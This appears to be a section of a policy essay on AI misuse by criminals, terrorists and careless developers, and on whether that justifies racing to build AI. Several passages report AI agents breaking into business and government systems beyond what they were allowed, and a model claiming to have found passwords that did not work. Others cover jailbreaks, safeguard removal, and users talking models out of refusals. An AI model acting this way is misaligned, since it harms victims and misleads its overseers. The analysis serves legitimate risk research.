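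Criminals also use other people's accounts. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole passwords for cloud services and used them to run AI models their victims had access to. Sysdig called this "LLMjacking" and calculated that it could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. The attackers planned to sell the access, so a buyer wouldn't need hacking skills to use it.

Someone without expensive hardware can run a downloaded model on rented computers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by putting its weights on cloud servers, and anyone else can do the same, renting by the hour. A gang can instead steal computing power, as criminals have done for years to mine cryptocurrency. Either way, running a model takes so few chips that the activity is hard to distinguish from ordinary business.

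Training at the frontier is different because it takes so many chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories exploit loopholes in American export controls to get more computing power than the controls were meant to allow. Exploiting these loopholes requires companies, suppliers and a great deal of money, so it helps a large developer rather than a gang.

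### Which developers neglect safety?

Some legal developers do much less about safety than others. The evidence that any of them is reckless in the strict sense is thin.

In a 2017 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum found 45 projects that aimed at AGI. Many were either corporate projects, which tended to do some safety work and say they wanted to benefit humanity, or academic projects, which tended to do no safety work and say they wanted to advance knowledge. A professor with two students might ignore safety simply because nothing they could build would be dangerous. A later edition of the survey counted 72 projects, but most were far too small to affect a race at the frontier.

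Evidence about the large developers is more worrying. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation, and none had published one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

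GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's tests. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for a working attack on software without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did. This suggests its developer has done some safety work, but much less than the leading developers.

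Weak safeguards can come from a lack of money, people or chips. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, and a company short of chips may be reluctant to use them for safety tests. This excuse is getting weaker, since investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion by July 2026. It is also a poor excuse for not publishing results, which takes almost no resources once the tests have been run. A company might have other reasons not to publish, such as reporting only to its own government.

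A lack of money doesn't explain every low rating. In the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, an expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. Meta and xAI, two of the richest developers in the world, got a D, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek. Yet Musk, xAI's owner, has endorsed pacing. He may be a careful developer under pressure or a reckless one who says the right things. The rating doesn't show which, because it covers only what a company does during the race.

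Moonshot is also hard to classify. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests in July. In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An indifferent company would have had little reason to make its own product worse, unless it feared regulators or bad publicity. K3.1 Pro still matched June's best closed models on AISI's cyber ranges. Moonshot seems to care somewhat about misuse, but not enough to keep the weights private.

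Companies that say they are careful have also caused serious incidents. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came from a company with one of the two highest ratings in the index. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model with much weaker safeguards, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. No company in the same edition of the index got more than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. The best and worst developers do differ, but outsiders should be slow to conclude that the best are careful and the worst are reckless.

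### Who depends on the frontier?

Large legal developers are the only actors considered here who build powerful models themselves, and even they may not be fully independent. If a reckless developer relies on distillation from the leaders' models, the leaders' progress raises the level it can reach. A pause by the leaders would then slow it down, though it could still advance through its own research. The size of the slowdown can't be estimated without knowing how much of the developer's ability was copied.

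Criminals and terrorists depend almost completely on progress at the frontier. If training costs fall sixfold a year, a model that a typical gang could afford to train would be about four years behind the frontier, while the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind. The lag for these groups therefore depends mostly on when a few companies decide to release model weights. If the leading companies paused and everyone else carried on, open-weight developers could bring these groups up to the paused frontier within about a year. Any further gains would have to come from developers that had not joined the pause.

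## What have criminals and terrorists done with AI so far?

Criminals have mostly used AI to commit familiar crimes faster, and at least one armed group has used it to fight better with weapons it already had. No publicly known mass-casualty attack has needed AI to succeed.

It is hard to tell from real cases how much difference AI made. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. An investigator can read what an offender asked a chatbot, but can't see how the crime would have gone without the chatbot.

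### Extortion, fraud and break-ins

The most detailed cases come from the companies whose models criminals used. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described an extortionist who used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running programs, against at least 17 organisations, including health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The extortionist used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much to demand, and to draft the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thought an operation like this would previously have taken a team.

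Two other cases in that report are better evidence that AI can replace skill. A ransomware seller in Britain charged $400 to $1,200 for programs. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have made their core parts work without Claude. North Korean workers held remote programming jobs at large American companies while relying on Claude for basic coding and professional English.

Anthropic is the main public source for these cases, and it did not name the extortionist's victims. Its investigators could see what the offenders typed, so they had good evidence of what the AI did. They had weaker evidence of what the offenders could not have done without it, because skilled programmers who want to save time ask for much the same help as unskilled ones.

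In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious case. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. If that is right, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets as they could without it. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that did not work. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests rules for when governments should alert each other against ten past incidents, and lists this one among those that deserve an alert.

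In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal group seeking money had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon judged that the group had limited skill. The group got in where owners had left weak passwords, and moved on when a target was well defended.

Google's reports describe a gradual change in how hackers use AI. In January 2025 its analysts found that hackers were getting more done with Gemini, the company's AI model, but had not gained new abilities. By November they had found malicious programs that use an AI model while running. One was still experimental and couldn't break into anything. Russian military hackers had used another against Ukraine. Ukraine's own computer emergency team had described that program months earlier, so the evidence for it doesn't come from Google's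 reports alone.

Fraud is easier to confirm, because the victim knows what happened. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated fake of a colleague. The police and the company both confirmed it. The thieves used AI to create the deception itself, whereas in many of the hacking cases AI mainly saved the attackers time.

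So far, AI seems to have done more to increase the number of capable criminals, and the number of victims each can handle, than to help criminals beat strong defences.

### A $6.3 billion theft and a web-wide scare

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). The case is borderline because the thieves behaved like a criminal gang but apparently worked for a government.

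The role of AI is just as hard to classify. According to Futurism's November account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, we can learn little from the theft about what AI does for attackers. It does suggest that companies give attackers a new way in when they connect AI tools to valuable systems, even if the attackers have no AI of their own.

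The other scare of that month began after security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and many people expected criminals with AI to attack before site owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

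By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, but five days is a short time, and a thief who gets into a server may wait weeks before doing anything the owner would notice. The precautions may also have worked, in which case the lack of reported mass attacks is better evidence about defenders than about criminals.

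Some break-ins in 2026 involved no criminals. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue AI agents built by four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of business and government systems that year. Victims may not know at first whether a break-in came from a criminal gang or a software company's agent.

### How Boko Haram used chatbots

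Public reports as late as December 2025 described terrorists using AI mostly for propaganda and tentative experiments. Klepper (2025), in *Making nightmares into reality*, described militant groups that were experimenting with AI "even if they aren't sure exactly what to do with it".

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher on terrorism and technology, published evidence that one of the deadliest groups had been well past that stage for years. She had done 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the group's rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State, and ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for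 AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she explains that she got access because she had worked on the group for almost a decade, and that it still took a lot of trust-building.

The former members said their factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, design explosive devices, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Foreign trainers, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps to teach commanders. One session had 30 to 50 people. Both factions set up AI units, which had between five and twenty members according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent their questions to these units.

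In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former fighter recalls that his side saw motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, asked AI how to jump over army trenches the same way, and managed it after some practice. Another told Juelich that his group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

The accounts of training sessions and special units are more credible than the accounts of results, because people from two factions that fight each other described similar arrangements with different outside contacts. Former members said their bombs had become more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, but experienced foreign jihadists were visiting the camps in the same period and could have taught them these skills. Defectors may also misremember, or tell a researcher what they think she wants to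 hear. Juelich did not try to measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

Armed groups can also improve very quickly without AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives the example of Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. So far, the cartels have picked up human skill from other wars, not knowledge of AI.

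Two findings of the Nigerian study matter for race models. First, the group mostly used the leading companies' own chatbots, with paid subscriptions, so it was barely behind the public frontier. Some chatbots refused some requests, but trained users got round the refusals. Juelich told AFP that the safeguards may have changed since, because her interviewees mostly described 2023 and 2024. Second, some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, though the group's use of AI stayed conventional. This supports the assumption that some capable armed groups would not see a catastrophe as a loss.

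Many terrorism analysts still expect gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect, with terrorists relying on commercial and open tools instead of building their own. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) think the global jihadist movement is too fractured to carry out another attack as sophisticated as September 11. Broekaert and Clarke expect neither the predictions of pandemonium nor the optimistic ones to prove accurate. Juelich's findings fit the cumulative view better than her headlines suggest, since smaller attack parties and better bombs are improvements to an ordinary insurgency. She does contradict earlier analysts on speed and organisation.

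### Lone attackers

Individuals have used chatbots too. On New Year's Day 2025 a US Army Special Forces soldier killed himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, slightly injuring seven people. The police said he had consulted ChatGPT, though his military background meant he was not a novice. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only public information.

The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes the organisation's work, reports more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These links could be weak or strong, because a list of this kind would include both a killer who asked a chatbot about opening hours and one who could not have built a bomb without it.

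### What happens when a tester asks for help

Since 2026, several organisations have posed as terrorists to see how AI models respond. The largest of these tests is Tech Against Terrorism's.

Its pilot, published in July 2026, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The questions came from 26 categories of terrorist misuse. Testers asked each question once, without retrying after a refusal. They judged uplift by comparing each answer with what a competent person could have found by searching the web for a similar amount of time. This is a better baseline than most such tests have.

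About a third of the responses gave real help beyond the web search. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. They refused about 80% of questions on explosives but complied with about two thirds of those on staying undetected, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. With the technical content unchanged, the models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user gave an innocent one. Two models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

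A second round in October covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

That rule is very strict. Suppose the test contained 200 mass-casualty requests and a model had a 0.5% chance of wrongly helping with each one. It would have a 63% chance of failing the test (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A strict rule makes sense if an attacker needs only one answer, but the failure rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary attacker would get help. It also gives every model equal weight, so a model nobody uses counts as much as ChatGPT. And Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has offered to help developers build better safeguards, so it benefits if people find the results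 alarming.

Other testers, however, got similar results. In March the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds, and eight of the chatbots helped to plan violence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. In November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Juelich.

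These tests measured willingness, and no tester carried out a plan to see whether it worked. Kempkey and colleagues split the expected harm from terrorism into the rate of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the severity of a success. They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two. They are less sure about severity, because a plan does not remove the physical obstacles to a large attack, which matter most for biological and chemical weapons.

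### A rich cult that mostly failed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that few terrorists have had. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, its own laboratories, members with scientific degrees, and a fortune that some estimates put at up to a billion dollars. It spent years trying to cause mass death.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but no deaths are known to have resulted. Its chemists also made the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. The factory that was supposed to make sarin by the ton never worked properly.

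*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum to argue that a similar group with AI could get step-by-step guidance and do far more damage. Whether that is true depends on why Aum failed. The cult could already get hold of published biology. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), stressed that it lacked the tacit knowledge people pick up by doing laboratory work alongside others who know how. It also worked in secret, so it couldn't easily ask outsiders what had gone wrong. An AI model that could only provide textbook information would not have helped much, but one that could privately diagnose a failed experiment might have.

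The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, more than Aum's biological attacks did despite the group's money. The FBI concluded that a single American biodefence scientist, who had professional skill and access to anthrax, had sent the letters.

There is no confirmed case of AI helping anyone carry out a biological attack. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* includes one near miss with a chemical or biological weapon among its ten incidents. Investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology.

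### Trials with novices

Since real cases are rare, researchers have run experiments. They give some people AI and others only the internet, set them the same task and compare the results. The main trials are OpenAI's of January 2024, Anthropic's of May 2025, and two from early 2026: *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong and colleagues.

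| Trial | Participants | Task | Result | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers | Slightly more accurate with AI, not statistically significant | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Small groups | Written plan for acquiring a weapon | Average score of 63% with AI, 25% without | Claude Opus 4 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate with AI | Models of 2025 |
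| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Work in a real laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Models of mid-2025 |

Written work improved a great deal between the first trial and the next two, presumably because the models did. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to work with AI or with only the internet, and gave them harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

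So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't settle whether there was a moderate effect or none.

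### Why paper and laboratory disagree

Somebody can pass a written test by copying out the model's answers to clearly stated questions, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it well enough for the AI to help, and then carry out its suggestions by hand.

Small risks of failure also compound over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 70% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If AI raises each step to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to about 11%, almost four times higher, though about nine in ten attempts still fail. Suppose instead that one step depends on manual skill, and a novice manages it only 5% of the time with or without AI. Then the chance of finishing can't exceed 5%, even if AI makes the other nine steps certain. So a model that beats experts on written tests can still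 be of little help to a beginner.

The laboratory trial may understate the danger in other ways. Its participants had eight weeks and no particular reason to persist, while Aum had years. A serious group would also look for a recruit with some training, and AI may help a mediocre biologist more than a beginner. Trials of novices provide little evidence about such people. AI could raise the success rate of actors who are already nearly capable without adding many new capable actors.

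### How old are the tested models?

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used AI models between June and August 2025. By December 2026, those models were about a year and a half old, and companies had released several better generations. If open-weight models are no further behind in biology than in general ability and hacking, anyone can now download a model whose capabilities are most of a year or more ahead of those in the trial.

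Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the models of late 2026, so people have to guess from written tests and the models' general progress. Companies have mostly been cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT Agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 describes several developers in the same position.

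Government testers have paid more attention to whether models answer at all than to whether the answers are useful. The importance of CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biological questions depends almost entirely on whether those answers are useful in a laboratory, which refusal rates don't measure.

### Predicting the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, starts from the premise that an attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent of her work in Nigeria.

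Casper told Pazzanese that a major event means a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds come from existing laws on frontier AI. All nine predictions are about how the first such attack happens, so none can be judged until there is one, and no publicly known attack clearly qualifies. The Binance theft was six times the damage threshold, but the thieves wanted money, and it is doubtful that AI enabled it. The 70 deaths on Tech Against Terrorism's list come from more than 30 separate cases.

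Casper thinks two things are fairly easy to predict. One is that the attack will be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that companies and government institutes already watch. But so far, Boko Haram has used AI for guns and conventional explosives, and the Las Vegas attacker used it for a vehicle bomb. A conventional bombing could cause more than 50 casualties with AI's help and still fall outside all three categories.

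Casper also expects the source to be either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This is hard to prove wrong, because it excludes little except a closed model with good safeguards, and after a massacre few people would call the safeguards good. The tests of 2026 do, however, leave little doubt that poorly safeguarded models already exist.

### What leaves no trace

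AI companies can only report misuse they can see. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account, and no company keeps a log of what they ask. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that offenders who make child abuse images already prefer open models for this reason. He also counted about 7,000 models on the Hugging Face website that people had altered to remove their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that such a model is close to an ideal terrorist technology because it is cheap, simple to use and unobserved.

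Juelich's interviews are valuable partly because they don't depend on company logs. Her sources could have described private models, but they mostly named ordinary commercial chatbots. That suggests terrorists did not feel much need to hide a few years ago. They may feel more need to as companies get better at catching them. Company reports would then show less misuse while the real amount stayed the same or grew.

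Companies also choose which cases to publish. They have reasons to keep quiet about a crime that makes their safeguards look weak, and reasons to publicise a dramatic one they stopped, especially if they want stricter rules for their competitors. The number of published cases could rise because crime is rising or because companies have hired more investigators. Outsiders can't tell which, since companies don't normally say how many accounts they examined or how many suspicious ones they missed.

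Courts and researchers are more independent but slow. *Guardrails Under Test* calls prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and only conduct that led to a charge. Foreign trainers were teaching Boko Haram's commanders to use chatbots in 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until July 2026. If another group began similar training in 2025 with much better models, the evidence might not appear until 2028.

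Failed attempts leave even less evidence. A would-be poisoner who gives up after a chatbot refuses never appears in any dataset, nor does one who gets an answer but fails to make the poison. So we can't tell from the record how many attacks safeguards have prevented, or how close anyone has come to succeeding.

The absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe so far is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems. It does suggest that recent chatbots haven't made mass murder easy, since many people had access to them and a few must have wanted to kill. But ChatGPT is only four years old, and even if the risk of a catastrophe had been 10% in each of those years, there would have been about a two in three chance of seeing none. For most of that time, the models were also much weaker than those anyone can download now.

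## Do they justify going faster?

If reckless developers won't stop, and terrorists will use whatever AI they can get, a careful developer may conclude that it should hurry. People who draw this conclusion give four reasons, only some of which concern criminals and terrorists: someone worse may otherwise build powerful AI first, defenders may need stronger AI than attackers, a large lead may leave time for safety work, and a dangerous period may be safer if it is short.

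### Before somebody worse gets there

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, made the best-known case for speed in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman 2024). He also thinks China could still win, so if democracies hold back, an authoritarian government may get this advantage and use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps for good.

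The worse a rival's success would be, the more extra danger racing can justify. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of winning at a careful pace, with a 10% risk of disaster whoever wins. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but the risk of disaster rises to 30%. Its own success is worth 1, the rival's success 0.5 and a disaster 0. The careful pace then has an expected value of 0.675 and racing 0.63, so the developer should not race. If the rival's success is as bad as a disaster, racing is better, by 0.56 to 0.45.

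A reckless rival strengthens the case for racing. If the rival's AI would cause a disaster 90% of the time whatever the careful developer does, and would be worth 0.5 otherwise, racing has an expected value of 0.57, compared with 0.475 for the careful pace. But if racing raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, its expected value falls to 0.44, and the careful pace is better. So a rival's recklessness justifies racing only if racing also makes a large difference to who wins.

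This argument is about states and large companies. A terrorist cell has no chance of building the first superintelligence, so nobody needs to race terrorists to build it.

### Stronger AI for defenders

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also worries about China, but in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* he accepts that criminals and terrorists will use AI too. He wants governments and companies to use it against them, in cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. Amodei agreed in November 2026 that AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

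There is good evidence for this in software. Anthropic's paper *2028* reports that, with access to the company's model Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who got the same model a year later would find those bugs already fixed.

But the Firefox team benefited because Anthropic gave the model to selected partners before releasing it more widely, which a company can do however fast it develops its models. If Anthropic had developed the model six months sooner and released it to everyone at once, defenders would have had no head start.

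Defenders also need different amounts of time for different threats. A browser maker can send out a fix within days, but a hospital may take years to replace its old computers, and a new vaccine needs factories. An AI model that speeds up the vaccine's design helps much less with the rest of the work, such as manufacturing.

### A lead to spend on safety

Anthropic's May 2026 paper makes the clearest case that a large lead improves safety. It estimated that American developers were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A major new capability would then reach China only in 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might be afraid to regulate. In early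 2025, Amodei described a similar worry about evenly matched countries to ChinaTalk.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the same argument about companies. Monitoring a model closely, or delaying it when something looks wrong, takes money and time that a company can spare only if it is ahead. He thinks that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

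A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. A company that always uses its lead to get further ahead has no more time for safety than one in second place. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) therefore counts "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it, as a separate requirement from progress in safety research.

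The argument applies to non-state actors only indirectly. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if Chinese developers fell further behind, criminals who rely on those models would too. But these criminals could switch to the best open-weight model from another country, which limits how far behind they could fall. A longer American lead also wouldn't hold back those who use American chatbots.

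### Getting the dangerous years over with

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the most general argument for speed, which covers every source of danger, including terrorists. They suppose that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The long-run risk depends on the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels.

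Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe before it reaches safety. The chance of catastrophe is 39% if the stage lasts 50 years and 22% if it lasts 25. Stopping progress at this stage is the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk eventually makes a catastrophe certain. If the risk never falls towards zero even as humanity advances, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make it more likely in the long run.

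They also give a reason to expect that the world will eventually become safer. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption to reduce risk. Total risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances. Faster growth makes people willing to pay for strict safety rules sooner.

The benefit is small. In their main example, the yearly risk is 0.1% and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. A sudden leap of ten years in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same formula, a leap of six months raises it by 0.03 points. If hurrying AI by six months adds more than a one in 2,000 chance of disaster, it does more harm than good. Even if the yearly risk were 1%, an added chance of one in 200 would cancel the benefit.

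An older version of the argument gives a similar figure. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the idea that superintelligence should come before other dangerous technologies, so that people face fewer of them without its help. It estimates the risk from those technologies at about 8% this century, slightly below its 10% estimate for AI. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, the risk is about 0.04% every six months.

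Risk may also come from developing technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, so without any change in policy it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). Speed makes no difference to the total risk if ζ is 1, but doubling the speed doubles that risk if ζ is 2. The race models imply something like the second case, because developers in a hurry take fewer precautions.

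The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one of the argument's own examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and an avoidable catastrophe becomes certain. Speeding up AI alone resembles this example if criminals get better models sooner while hospitals replace their computers at the usual rate.

*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, concluded from a later version of the paper that risk "is outrun", but according to the passage it quotes, faster growth can increase risk. In the abstract of the 2025 version, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim only that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high". In 2024 they also warned that their results are no argument against regulating risky technology, and that opponents of heavy regulation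 such as Andreessen would need other reasons.

### Would a slowdown work, and would it end?

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who doubt that people should slow AI down, restated their objections in 2026. Cowen's March column in The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, ran under the line that it is tempting for the government to put brakes on AI but "our enemies won't". According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he mainly opposed nationalisation, which he thought would give competitors the lead because governments are bad at large software projects. That summer, Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it down significantly.

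These two positions are consistent if a government can slow its own companies but not the rest of the world. That limit is a serious objection to one country slowing down alone, but a weaker objection to an agreement between countries. It gives no reason to go faster than companies already do. If little can change the pace of AI, deliberate acceleration can't change it much either.

Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as to buy Nvidia shares. Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, and someone who expects AI to become very powerful may consistently expect both large profits and serious danger.

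Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that past efforts of this kind have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". He also sees little reason to expect dramatic gains soon in people's ability to control AI, so he expects a pause to achieve little. He notes that the number of countries and organisations that can make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast, which makes a pause harder to enforce.

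Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of never restarting is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She may be too confident, since many countries have restricted nuclear power for decades. But the harm of a needless restriction has to be weighed against the chance of disaster, and Hanson and Grace seem to disagree more about that chance than about the history of regulation.

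A commenter on Overcoming Bias gave a better answer to Hanson's doubts about progress in control. The commenter argued that companies in less of a hurry could apply what they already know, even without brilliant new ideas, and expected nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes. Hanson's remark that the number of actors is growing also counts against acceleration, because faster progress gives more of them powerful AI sooner.

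### Do the followers copy or keep their own pace?

Whether speed helps against reckless or malicious people depends on how they get their AI. Suppose leading companies would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and others would have it six months later. Now suppose the leaders hurry and reach it in 18 months.

| How followers progress | Leaders' speed | Leaders reach it | Followers reach it | Defenders' time |
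|---|---|---|---|---|
| They copy the leaders after six months | Normal | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| They copy the leaders after six months | Faster | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| They make their own progress | Normal | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| They make their own progress | Faster | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |

If followers copy the leader, hurrying brings the danger six months closer and gives defenders no extra time with the new capability. Hospitals, vaccine makers and legislators also lose six months of preparation. If followers make their own progress, hurrying doubles the defenders' time with the capability without bringing the danger closer.

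Real followers may copy the leader for some of their progress and make the rest independently. If three quarters of it comes from copying, a leader who speeds up by six months brings the followers' capability forward by 4.5 months and lengthens the lead by only 1.5 months.

Speed could help in one way even against pure copiers. If leaders permanently doubled their pace, a six-month lag would cover as much progress as a year did before, so defenders' AI would be further ahead of attackers' AI. That could matter where one AI works directly against another, such as in spotting intruders on a network, but it matters less where defenders need months to act on the AI's findings.

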